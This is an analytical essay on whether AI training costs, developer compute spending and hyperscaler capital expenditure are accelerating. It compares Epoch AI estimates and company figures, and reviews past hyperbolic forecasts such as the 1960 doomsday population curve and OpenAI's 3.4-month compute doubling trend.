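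This can mislead. Suppose the established kind of model grows fourfold a year, while a new kind starts a thousand times smaller and grows tenfold. The new models take about seven and a half years to catch up. If the sample has equal numbers of both, its average on a logarithmic scale drops when the new models enter and then grows 6.3-fold a year. A curve fitted to that period would show growth speeding up from fourfold, though the largest models grew fourfold throughout. If the new models slow to fourfold growth when they reach the frontier, the average also returns to growing fourfold a year.

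Looking only at the largest models removes most of this effect, but the choice of sample can also bias a trend downward. In a 2023 study, Epoch AI used the same method on two samples and found that dollar costs grew 3.2-fold a year across all 124 systems but only about 1.6-fold a year among 25 "large-scale" systems. Epoch AI selected the second group for using unusually large amounts of computation, which gave weight to early outliers such as the AlphaGo systems. These outliers raised the starting level and made later growth look slow. Epoch AI noted that the gap could not last long, because ordinary systems would soon have cost more than the largest ones.

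### Three trends that are not a series

The 2024 test covered computation. Nobody appears to have repeated it with later data or published the same comparison for dollar costs. The cost studies fit a single exponential or derive a growth rate from other trends. Comparing their growth rates can show acceleration only if the studies measure the same thing.

| Growth in cost per year | Doubling time | Models | Period | Method |
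|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 18 months | 25 large-scale systems | 2015–2022 | Computation divided by average GPU cost-effectiveness |
| 2.4-fold | 9.5 months | 41 models in the top ten at release | 2015–2023 | Lost value and electricity |
| 2.5-fold | 9 months | 36 models in the top ten at release | 2015–2023 | Rental prices |
| About 3-fold | 8 months | 22 of the top-ten models, without TPUs | 2015–2023 | Lost value and electricity |
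| About 3-fold | 8 months | Largest run each year | Historical trend as of 2025 | Purchase price, derived from other trends |
| 3.5-fold | 6.6 months | Probably the largest language models | Probably since 2020 | Probably derived from other trends |

The 2.4-fold trend is the best documented. Its 90 percent interval runs from 2.0 to 2.9, and the growth rate changed little when the researchers looked at the top three, five or twenty models instead of the top ten. (An earlier version of the paper used 45 models instead of 41.)

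The eight-month figure comes from *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months*, by Cottier and Rahman (2024), who also worked on *The rising costs*. Epoch AI's database page *Data on AI Models* (September 2025) has the eight-month headline directly above text that gives growth of 2.4-fold a year, which means doubling every nine and a half months. Eight months does match the rate in *The rising costs* when TPUs are excluded, which may be where the headline came from. Both figures describe the same body of data, so the difference between them is not evidence that cost growth sped up.

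Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, lists the 3.5-fold rate next to a 5-fold annual increase in the training computation of the five largest language models since 2020. It does not specify a separate sample or period for costs, but the 3.5-fold rate is very close to growth in computation divided by growth in cost-effectiveness.

### Checking the trends against computation

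For a run on a given cluster, with utilization held constant,

training computation = purchase price of the cluster × computing speed per dollar × length of the run.

The growth factors multiply in the same way.

A longer run doesn't change what the cluster cost to buy, but it does raise the rental bill or the value lost. For costs measured in either of those ways, the length of the run is already included, and the relation is simply

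training computation = training cost × computation per dollar.

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates that the computation used to train the largest language models has grown 4.8-fold a year since 2020. According to Epoch AI's study of run lengths, their training runs have become 1.4 times as long each year, and hardware about 1.35 times as cost-effective. Dividing 4.8 by 1.35 gives growth in training cost of about 3.6-fold a year, almost the same as the dashboard's figure. Dividing again by 1.4 shows that the purchase price of the clusters has grown 2.5-fold a year.

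More than a quarter of the growth in training cost, measured on a logarithmic scale, therefore came from using clusters for longer. Runs can't keep getting longer for many more years. Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months aren't worthwhile, because a developer who started later could use better chips and algorithms, and that the largest runs will reach this length around 2027. Growth in training cost would then slow to 2.5-fold a year if spending on clusters kept growing at that rate.

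The older trend passes the same check. *The rising costs* assumes that chips become 1.38 times as cost-effective each year. Combined with its 2.4-fold annual growth in cost, this implies that computation grows 3.3-fold a year, the same rate that Epoch AI's kinked curve gave for the ten largest models after 2018 with the AlphaGo systems included.

The growth estimates of 2.4 and 3.5 can both be right because they describe different groups of models. The 2.4 figure applies to a broad sample of top-ten models, whose computation grew about 3.3-fold a year, and the 3.5 figure applies to top-five language models, whose computation grew about 5-fold a year. Showing acceleration would require a rising growth rate within one of these groups.

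Epoch AI has published three estimates of growth in the computation used to train the largest language models. The estimate from data to May 2024 was 5.0-fold a year from mid-2020, the one in its study of run lengths about a year later was 4.8-fold a year since 2020, and the one on its November 2026 dashboard was 5-fold a year since 2020. The first estimate used the ten largest models and the others used the five largest. Strongly accelerating growth would have raised the average as later years were added, but it stayed near 5-fold. This test is not very sensitive, because the periods overlap and a recent change would be diluted in the average.

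Growth in cost can speed up even when computation grows at a steady rate. If computation kept growing 5-fold a year while annual gains in cost-effectiveness fell from 50 percent to 30 percent, annual growth in cost would rise from 3.3-fold to 3.8-fold. Costs would accelerate because chips were improving more slowly, which is the opposite of the proposed feedback loop.

A cost trend calculated by dividing one exponential by another is always exponential, so it adds no independent evidence about the shape of the curve. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) states in a note that its 3-fold trend was derived from computation, cost-effectiveness and run length, not from a fit to costs. The 2023 study made a similar point about its own main estimate. Only estimates based on the actual hardware used in each run could show whether dollar costs depart from an exponential.

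### Growth over successive periods

There is no published fit to dollar costs, so the best alternative is to compare growth between well-known runs. *The rising costs* estimates that the hardware cost of developing a model rose from $4 million for GPT-3 to $90 million for GPT-4. It multiplies the cost of both final runs by 2.2, a typical factor, to allow for experiments, so the estimated cost of the final runs grew at the same rate.

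The next large step is Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it cost $490 million to train, or about $2 for each of its 246 million chip-hours. That rate is within Denain and Wu's range of rental prices, so it may be fairer to compare the $490 million with the rental-style figure for GPT-4 than with the $40 million.

| Period | Rise in cost | Growth per year |
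|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to GPT-4, May 2020 to March 2023 | about 22-fold | 3.0-fold |
| GPT-4 at $40 million to Grok 4, March 2023 to July 2025 | 12-fold | 2.9-fold |
| GPT-4 at $79 million to Grok 4, same period | 6-fold | 2.2-fold |
| GPT-4 to the highest known cost in July 2026 | about 10-fold | 2.0-fold |

The last row uses Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, a chart of the highest cost to date among Epoch AI's estimates. It measures the cost of every run as lost hardware value plus electricity, in 2023 dollars, so its tenfold rise does not mix methods. If Grok 4 set the current record, costs measured this way grew about 2.7-fold a year up to its release.

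None of these comparisons shows growth speeding up after GPT-4, but they can't rule it out either, because each depends on two uncertain estimates. If one estimate were off by a factor of three, the 2.9-fold rate would become 1.8-fold or 4.7-fold. That range is wider than the change any plausible acceleration would produce in so short a time.

Epoch AI found that the hardware cost of leading AI supercomputers rose 1.9-fold a year from 2019. The cost of the most expensive machine rose faster, by about 3.3-fold a year, from $200 million in June 2022 (Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory) to over $7 billion in June 2025 (xAI's Colossus). Part of that increase came from the record passing from a government laboratory to an AI company. A curve fitted only to the records would include the effect of that change in its growth rate.

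### The most expensive known run

Grok 4 was still the largest known training run in September 2026, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP according to Epoch AI. It used 25 times as much computation as GPT-4 and cost 12 times as much, so a dollar bought about twice as much computation. That is an improvement of 36 percent a year, which agrees well with the measured trend in hardware.

The Grok 4 estimate is still uncertain. To supply that much computation in 246 million chip-hours, each H100 must have averaged about 565 trillion operations per second. That is 57 percent of the chip's peak speed with 16-bit numbers, or 29 percent of its peak with 8-bit numbers. The 16-bit figure is near the top of the 20 to 60 percent range in Epoch AI's historical data. If xAI used 16-bit numbers and reached only 35 percent of peak speed, the run needed about 400 million chip-hours and cost about $800 million. Epoch AI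 based its chip-hour figure partly on an assumption about how much xAI scaled up from its previous model, Grok 3.

If the cost of the most expensive run had kept growing 2.4-fold a year from Grok 4's $490 million, it would have reached about $1.7 billion by December 2026, or $2.8 billion at 3.5-fold a year. No run with a published estimate comes close to either figure.

The flattening could be a real pause in the growth of final runs, or developers may have trained much more expensive models without disclosing enough for anyone to estimate the cost. Poleg warns that the estimates cover only a subset of models and that the record can change as Epoch AI adds more. Missing runs at the end of a series are especially harmful to a test for acceleration because the last few points most influence whether the curve appears to bend. A hyperbola would fit the published record as of late 2026 poorly,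 but missing data may explain some of the flattening.

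## Total spending by AI developers and cloud companies

The highest published cost of a single training run has barely risen since July 2025, but spending on computing has kept growing fast. Anthropic's spending has roughly quadrupled each year since 2023 and OpenAI's has roughly tripled, while the largest cloud companies have raised their capital expenditure by about 70 percent a year. The computing power of the AI chips sold grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since. Of these series, capital expenditure shows the strongest evidence of acceleration, though most of its speedup came in a single step.

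### Final runs as a share of research spending

About a tenth of OpenAI's 2024 spending on computing for research and development went to final training runs. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, and models it never released.

Epoch AI based this estimate on press reports about documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024. According to those reports, OpenAI would spend $3 billion on computing for training and $1.8 billion on serving users that year. It would also book $1 billion for research computing, whose cost it was spreading over "multiple years". Epoch AI took this to mean two years, which brings research computing to $2 billion and total R&D computing to $5 billion.

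Epoch AI estimated the cost of the final training runs for the models that OpenAI released or announced up to March 2025. The largest run was GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI assumed it used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. The middle of those ranges gives about $400 million, out of roughly $480 million for all the models.

The result doesn't depend much on the two-year guess. Spreading the research cost over three years would raise R&D computing to $6 billion and lower the final runs' share from 9.6 percent to 8 percent. Counting only the $1 billion that OpenAI booked would raise that share to 12 percent. Treating the "training" figure in a company's accounts as the cost of final runs would cause a larger error, since the $3 billion under that label was about six times that cost.

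Denain and Wu repeated the analysis for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that had to publish accounts when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Final training runs accounted for 22.6 percent of MiniMax's $141 million in R&D computing spending and 12.3 percent of Z.ai's $216 million. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share is 12.2 percent, which is somewhat too low because the total still includes MiniMax's other research on Hailuo.

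These are shares of spending. Final training runs probably make up a larger share of computation, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

A developer that follows others should need fewer experiments, so it might spend a larger share of its budget on final runs. MiniMax fits that expectation but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to show what determines the share. Nothing keeps the share constant, and the cost of final runs can only be a proxy for the research budget if the share is constant.

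The share of OpenAI's R&D compute spending that went to final training runs of its flagship models apparently fell within a year. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* estimates that the company's total R&D compute spending rose 80 percent, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. A curve fitted only to the final runs would have turned downward over the same period.

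### What Anthropic and OpenAI spend on computing

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, so figures for its recent spending come from company accounts. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by an investment research firm, gives compute and infrastructure expenses of $18.8 billion for the first nine months of 2026, 4.3 times the $4.4 billion for the same months of 2025. Third-quarter expenses were $9.9 billion. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023. Since then, its spending has grown fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

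Quarterly growth in Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending has sped up in 2026. Revenue was 2.08 times this spending in the second quarter, which implies spending of about $5.6 billion and leaves about $3.4 billion for the first. Spending rose 64 percent from the first quarter to the second and 78 percent from the second to the third.

Part of that last rise came from buying computing at higher prices. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company's statement that $5.0 billion of the quarter's computing came under short-term commitments, which cost "significantly more" than its multi-year contracts. The filing doesn't give the premium. If it was 50 percent, and Anthropic bought no short-term computing in the second quarter, the third-quarter bill at long-term prices would have been about $8.2 billion, a rise of 48 percent,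 and growth would have slowed.

The premium may also distort the next few quarters in the opposite direction. Anthropic plans to replace short-term computing with cheaper long-term capacity, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), so its spending could grow more slowly than its computing. Even so, Anthropic had already committed to pay $69.8 billion in the year from October 2026, about 3.3 times its spending over the previous twelve months. Nearly all of that commitment is for computing and infrastructure.

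OpenAI has not published comparable accounts. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites media reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, and testimony by its president, Greg Brockman, that it would spend $50 billion in 2026. As a rough check, Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites press reports of OpenAI's audited accounts, which show $34 billion of costs in 2025. Close to half went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of computing.

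OpenAI's electrical capacity is a useful second measure because price changes don't affect it. The data centers OpenAI uses had 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025, so capacity roughly tripled each year. Computing power grew faster because newer chips do more with each watt. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that it roughly quadrupled in each of those two years.

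The two companies' computing bills aren't fully comparable. Cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon also sell access to both developers' models. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, Anthropic pays for the computing behind those sales, but OpenAI did not before 2026. Including it would have raised OpenAI's 2025 total by perhaps a quarter. If the $50 billion plan includes it, OpenAI's spending will grow about 2.5-fold in 2026, instead of threefold, when the same costs are counted in both years.

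Only part of either bill pays for developing models.

| Company and period | R&D computing | Serving users | R&D share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | – | – | about half |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | most of $8.9 billion | less than a third | – |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
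| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

The Anthropic figures for 2025 are Epoch AI's interpretation of press reports, and those for 2026 come from *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). The share of spending that goes to serving users rose at OpenAI and seems to have fallen at Anthropic, so growth in total spending is an unreliable guide to growth in research spending. The share that goes to final training runs is unknown for most of these periods, but in OpenAI's 2024 budget it was about 7 percent of all computing.

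### Capital expenditure by the cloud companies

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing from hyperscalers, the largest cloud and data-center companies. Hyperscalers buy buildings and equipment that they will use for years, both for customers and for their own products. Their capital expenditure therefore rises before the developers' bills do, and it includes much that is unrelated to frontier AI. Amazon's, for example, includes spending on trucks, warehouses and a satellite constellation.

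Data from before GPT-4 are patchy. Voronoi, a site for data graphics, gives combined spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft of $23.8 billion in 2015, $94.2 billion in 2020 and $224 billion in 2024. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective* has more careful figures for the last two years. They include equipment that the companies acquire through finance leases, which work much like buying on credit.

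| Year | Four companies' capital expenditure | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $24 billion | |
| 2020 | $94 billion | 32% a year from 2015 |
| 2024 | $224 billion (Voronoi) or $251 billion (Platformonomics) | 24% a year from 2020, on Voronoi's figures |
| 2025 | $416 billion | 66% |
| 2026 (company guidance) | up to $740 billion | up to 78% |

The two figures for 2024 use different definitions of spending, and switching from one definition to the other can easily be mistaken for acceleration. Combining $224 billion for 2024 from one source with $416 billion for 2025 from the other gives growth of 86 percent in 2025, followed by an apparent slowdown in 2026.

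Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* avoids the problem by taking cash spending and new finance leases directly from the companies' financial filings. It adds Oracle to the four and finds growth of about 70 percent a year since GPT-4's release in March 2023. If the four companies' spending also grew at that pace between 2023 and 2024, it grew only a little over 10 percent a year from 2020 to 2023, so growth jumped and has since stayed high.

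Epoch AI extrapolated its trend to $770 billion for the five companies in 2026, and noted that companies and analysts expected somewhat less. The companies have since raised their plans. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026) lists planned spending of about $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta.

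These add up to $740 billion without Oracle, which the $770 billion figure includes. Applying the 1.7-fold trend to the same four companies' $416 billion gives about $707 billion, so their plans are up to 5 percent above the trend.

Some of this money will pay for higher prices. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, memory makes up 63 percent of the component cost of AI chips, up from 52 percent in early 2024. Memory prices have risen sharply in 2026. The increase in spending growth from 66 percent in 2025 to 78 percent in 2026 is small enough that more expensive memory could account for it.

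### Computing power of the chips sold

Epoch AI finds a clear slowdown when it measures chip sales by computing power, which removes the effect of prices. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew at a rate of roughly sixfold a year in 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off a rush for Nvidia's new H100, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

The slower rate agrees with the spending figures. Nvidia's AI revenue more than quadrupled in 2023 and then grew by around 70 percent a year. Combined with the 49 percent annual gain in performance per dollar, that means the computing power sold grew about 2.5-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, a little over half of this growth comes from higher spending and the rest from better chips.

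An earlier estimate by Epoch AI appears to show faster growth. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), which summarizes that work, reports growth of 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90 percent interval of 2.7 to 4.1. But one year of sixfold growth followed by two years of 2.5-fold growth also averages about 3.3-fold a year. A single exponential fitted to the whole period hides this slowdown, and extending it from the end of 2025 would have produced too high a forecast.

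Epoch AI sees some signs that growth has slowed further since 2024, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a gap between products, as Nvidia had booked no sales of its next generation of chips, Rubin, by the end of July 2026. New chips can also raise growth sharply. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, increased its shipments by about 65 percent between the second and third quarters of 2026, and because the newer TPUs are more powerful, the computing power it shipped doubled. At that pace, the computing power it ships would grow 16-fold in a year.

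### Successive growth rates

The next table gives each series' growth over the previous year. A cell with 3 means that the quantity tripled.

| Series | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power of AI chips sold | 6 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | Slowed once, with spurts |
| Nvidia's AI sales in dollars | over 4 | about 1.7 | about 1.7 | – | Slowed once |
| OpenAI's electrical capacity | – | 3.0 | 3.2 | 2.6–3.2 (forecast) | Steady |
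| OpenAI's compute spending | – | – | 2.4–2.8 | 3.1 (plan) | Possibly accelerating |
| Anthropic's compute spending | – | about 6 | about 2.6 | 4.3 (nine months) | Spurts |
| Both companies' compute spending | – | – | 2.4–2.8 | about 3.5 | Possibly accelerating |
| Four hyperscalers' capital expenditure | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 1.8 (guidance) | Sped up, mostly once |

Several figures in the table are approximate. The 2.5 for chips is a single rate that Epoch AI fitted to the whole period since 2024, and the 1.2 for hyperscalers is an average over 2020 to 2024. Anthropic's 2024 spending, about $2.4 billion to $2.8 billion, is inferred from reports that its cloud bill was just over 40 percent of OpenAI's. The combined figure for 2026 is based on the assumptions that OpenAI meets its plan and that Anthropic spends as much in the fourth quarter as in the third.

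The two developers' combined spending is the most interesting case, because neither can raise the total just by catching up with the other. Its growth appears to rise from about 2.6-fold to 3.5-fold. If OpenAI's plan includes computing that Microsoft used to pay for, the second figure drops to about 2.9-fold. The price of renting AI chips also rose by about 30 percent in early 2026, so some of the remaining increase may reflect higher prices. Growth may have accelerated modestly, but two growth rates with errors this large aren't enough to show it.

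The increase in the growth rate of hyperscalers' spending is far too large to be explained by errors. Two exponentials joined around 2023 would describe the spending well, and there has been little sign since then of the continuing rise in the growth rate that a hyperbola requires.

### How steady growth can look like acceleration

A hyperbola can fit Anthropic's last three quarters exactly because there are only three data points, as with the last three years of chip sales. The curve for Anthropic reaches infinity around the beginning of 2028. If short-term computing carried the 50 percent premium assumed above, growth slowed in the third quarter and the curve no longer reaches infinity.

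Rounding can have a similar effect. OpenAI's published capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 could be anything from 0.15 to 0.25, so its capacity could have grown between 2.2-fold and 4.3-fold in 2024, and between 2.8-fold and 3.5-fold in 2025. The published numbers are therefore compatible with a sharp speedup, a sharp slowdown, or no change.

A low starting base makes spending grow fast, but it doesn't make the growth rate rise. Anthropic had to add only about $2 billion to reach six times its 2023 spending, and its growth rate then fell. But when a large, slow-growing total includes a small, fast-growing item, the total's growth rate does rise.

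Suppose a company spends $90 billion every year on warehouses and ordinary servers. It also spends $10 billion on AI in the first year, and that amount doubles every year.

| Year | Ordinary spending | AI spending | Total | Growth of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $90 billion | $10 billion | $100 billion | |
| 1 | $90 billion | $20 billion | $110 billion | 10% |
| 2 | $90 billion | $40 billion | $130 billion | 18% |
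| 3 | $90 billion | $80 billion | $170 billion | 31% |
| 4 | $90 billion | $160 billion | $250 billion | 47% |
| 5 | $90 billion | $320 billion | $410 billion | 64% |

The total's growth rate rises every year, although neither part's growth rate does. The total therefore curves upward on a logarithmic chart, and a hyperbola could fit these six points quite well. But its growth rate can never exceed 100 percent, because AI spending only doubles each year, and the total approaches that rate as AI becomes nearly all of it. Hyperscaler capital expenditure also combines fast-growing AI spending with spending that grows more slowly, so part of its acceleration since 2020 probably comes from AI's rising share of a budget that once went mostly to other things.

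Spending can also move from one company to another. Suppose the world's AI computing triples every year while one developer's share of it rises from 10 percent to 12 percent and then to 18 percent. That developer's computing grows 3.6-fold in the first year and 4.5-fold in the second, even though worldwide growth stays the same.

In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. The deal gave Anthropic more computing power without adding any chips to the world's supply. At the full price it would cost $3.75 billion a quarter, while Anthropic's total spending rose by $4.3 billion from the second quarter to the third. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* makes a related point about revenue, suggesting that Anthropic be combined with OpenAI because Anthropic was overtaking a larger rival.

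The five largest hyperscalers owned 63 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in early 2024 and 71 percent at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so their capacity grew only about 7 percent a year faster than the world's. Their share of capital expenditure by companies in the S&P 500 rose much more, from 13 percent in 2020 to 30 percent in 2025 (S&P Global, 2026), so their spending grew about 18 percent a year faster than the total. Some of the increase is new investment in AI, and some replaces servers that other companies would once have bought for themselves.

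## Earlier extrapolations compared with what happened

Forecasters who extended the steepest curves overestimated growth. For AI training, their projections were more than 900 times too high within a few years. Others argued that rising costs would soon end the growth in training runs. They were right that the steepest trend couldn't last, but slower growth continued well past the dates they gave. In the last two years, forecasts have more often been too low than too high.

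### Infinite population in November 2026

The best-known hyperbolic forecast gave an infinite world population for Friday, 13 November 2026, when the actual population was about 8.3 billion.

The formula comes from Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*. They collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, and fitted the curve

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

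where N is the number of people and t is the year. The estimates typically lay within about 7 percent of the curve. The stated uncertainty about the date was 5.5 years either way.

Biologists usually assume that a population grows more slowly as it gets larger, because its members compete for food. Von Foerster and colleagues assumed that the growth rate of a species that can communicate rises with its numbers, because more people can cooperate more effectively against nature.

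"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", a 1960 paper that fitted a hyperbolic curve to world population, argued that its forecast was fairly safe because it reached only 4 percent beyond the last data point. That is true in calendar years, but measured in doublings, the extrapolation was at least as long as the history behind it. Population on the fitted curve doubled fewer than five times in the first 1,958 years A.D., and would have doubled another five times by late 2024.

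The next table compares the curve with United Nations estimates.

| Year | Population on the curve | Actual population | Annual growth the curve required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.1 billion | 1.9% |
| 1990 | 5.1 billion | 5.3 billion | 2.7% |
| 2000 | 7.0 billion | 6.2 billion | 3.8% |
| 2010 | 11 billion | 7.0 billion | 6% |
| 2020 | 29 billion | 7.9 billion | 16% |

Population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and has since halved, as David Roodman noted in a 2020 essay for the funder Open Philanthropy. The curve required only 1.7 percent in 1968, so population moved ahead of it. According to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, population was still ahead in 1994. For a quarter of a century after growth began to slow, someone who checked only the totals would have thought the forecast was succeeding. Checking the growth rate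 would have revealed the problem by the late 1970s.

The curve failed because technology kept improving but no longer made population grow faster. Roodman explains that for most of history, better farming led to more people and did little for living standards. In the last century, people in most of the world became richer and had fewer children.

Von Foerster and colleagues had called for cutting the birth rate by about half, so they knew population growth could depart from the curve. Their margin of 5.5 years covered only the scatter of the data around the curve, not the chance that the curve would stop applying.

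### World output since 10,000 BCE

Roodman instead fitted a hyperbola to world economic output, which can keep growing after people choose smaller families. His series starts in 10,000 BCE at $1.6 billion a year in 1990 dollars, which assumes four million people each living on $400 a year. It ends in 2019 at $73.6 trillion.

Roodman also added randomness, so that simulated histories could include setbacks like the Black Death. He hoped the model would then make infinite output possible but not inevitable. Instead, the median date for this singularity was 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way, and the chance of no singularity was 1 in 10⁶⁹. He called this a paradox, because a model that described the past even better still predicted something impossible.

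He then tested the model by fitting it only to data before a given date and simulating later output. If the model were right, actual output would be equally likely to fall at any percentile of the simulations. But output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile, and the four values since 1990 were all at low percentiles. Output grew faster in the nineteenth century than the model predicted from earlier history, and it has grown more slowly than predicted in recent decades.

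It is too early to check Roodman's forecast for 2047, but world output is already well below the path he projected. His fitted line reaches $500 trillion in 2037. Reaching that level would take average growth of 11 percent a year from 2019, and growth since 2019 has been around 3 percent.

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, questioned the data behind hyperbolic growth fits. Garfinkel examined the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 claim that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the start of farming until the twentieth century. Garfinkel traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC back to a single speculative paragraph in a much older book.

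Garfinkel agreed that growth sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but found almost no evidence that this continued an older hyperbolic trend. A one-time jump to a higher growth rate fit the data at least as well. He also used more recent data to re-estimate one of the main parameters in Kremer's theoretical model. With some estimation methods, the model no longer predicted hyperbolic growth.

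A reply under the post accepted much of the criticism of the data. The apparent acceleration between 10,000 BC and AD 1500 would disappear if the population estimate for AD 1 were wrong by a factor of 1.5, and the commenter thought the real error could easily be larger. The commenter still preferred continuous acceleration, because three exponentials joined together have many more parameters than a hyperbola and should therefore have to fit much better to be preferred. The commenter also argued that growth kept accelerating after 1500, where the data are best, while a single jump would have left the growth rate steady.

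The commenter also noticed that Garfinkel's breaks fell at different dates in different data series. Random fluctuations around a smoothly accelerating trend would produce breaks like these. Another participant thought counting parameters was a weak argument and found specific causes for sudden shifts more convincing than a general story about accumulating knowledge.

The same disagreement arises over the cost of computing, where a hyperbola and joined exponentials fit the record about equally well. The early data are even worse in this case. The commenter acknowledged that slow growth in recent decades is also evidence against continuous acceleration. The historical record therefore gives little support to a forecast of a singularity in 2047, though it can't rule out another speedup.

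### OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time

The most influential extrapolation in AI was a very steep exponential. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimated that the computation used to train well-known AI systems grew more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, and AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 Go-playing system, doubling every 3.4 months. An early version of the post, quoted in AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results*, gave 3.5 months, which changes a five-year forecast by a factor of only 1.4.

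OpenAI later added data back to 1959, which showed computation doubling about every two years until 2012. The full curve was therefore a piecewise exponential with a single large speedup.

In its forecast, OpenAI wrote that cost would eventually limit the trend, but that it would be a mistake to be confident the trend would stop in the short term. Greg Brockman, one of the company's founders, went further at a congressional hearing in 2018, saying OpenAI expected the trend to continue for five years.

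The “AI and Compute” trend had already ended by 2021. *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* (2021) found that the computation used in the largest training runs doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times in the previous three years. Staying on the trend would have required a model trained with about 100 times the computation used for GPT-3.

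The result depended on the estimate of training compute for AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that played the video game StarCraft. With an earlier estimate of 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the trend seemed roughly on track. That estimate assumed that 600 software agents had each trained for 14 days on their own chips. The 2021 post argued that DeepMind had trained them one after another, and used details from a later paper to get 2 × 10²³ FLOP. A reader then pointed out that the post had mixed up chips and circuit boards, and correcting this cut the estimate to 6 × 10²² FLOP. The first and last estimates differ by a factor of 40, or more than five doublings.

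The next table compares the training compute of three later models with a version of the trend line that policy researchers at Georgetown University fitted in 2022. This version passes through 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP on the day of GPT-3's release and doubles every 3.4 months.

| Model | Trend line (FLOP) | Actual estimate (FLOP) | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, May 2020 | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 3 × 10²³ | over 5-fold |
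| GPT-4, March 2023 | 1.6 × 10²⁷ | 2 × 10²⁵ | about 80-fold |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | 4.7 × 10²⁹ | 5 × 10²⁶ | over 900-fold |

This is a lenient test. AlphaGo Zero was far above that line, so a trend extended from AlphaGo Zero itself would have missed by about 50 times more.

Epoch AI's explanation for the slowdown is that early experiments were too small to need large clusters, and OpenAI's own history of the field fits this. Most results from 2012 to 2014 used one to eight graphics processors, and large-scale results from 2014 to 2016 used 10 to 100. Even in 2018, the hardware for the largest runs cost only a few million dollars.

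Growth was still fast. *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear* (Meyer, 2024) reports that a 2022 study covering more models found a doubling time of about six months since the early 2010s. By comparing curves, Epoch AI later dated the slowdown among the largest models to about 2018. OpenAI correctly forecast that growth would continue but got the rate wrong.

### Arguments that cost would stop the trend

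Two months after OpenAI's post, Carey (2018) calculated in *Interpreting AI compute trends* how long anyone could afford to continue the trend. He estimated that AlphaGo Zero had cost about $10 million, including experiments. The computation used by the largest projects was growing tenfold a year, while the price of computation fell tenfold only every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest project would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.

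Carey assumed that a company could spend at most $20 billion on one project, about the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google. He assumed that the US government could spend $200 billion, or 1 percent of GDP, the share it spent on the Manhattan Project. At the trend's pace, a company would reach its limit in 3.5 to 4.5 years and the government in 5 to 6. A thousandfold improvement in specialized hardware would add 3 or 4 years. He concluded that the trend could last at most 3.5 to 10 years.

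*On AI and Compute* (2019), a commentary on Carey's post, estimated that companies could sustain the trend for about 2.5 more years, until late 2021.

These were upper limits on how long the 3.4-month doubling trend could last. They were correct, but the trend ended too soon to test them. Brockman's five-year forecast was wrong, and Carey was right to call it bold.

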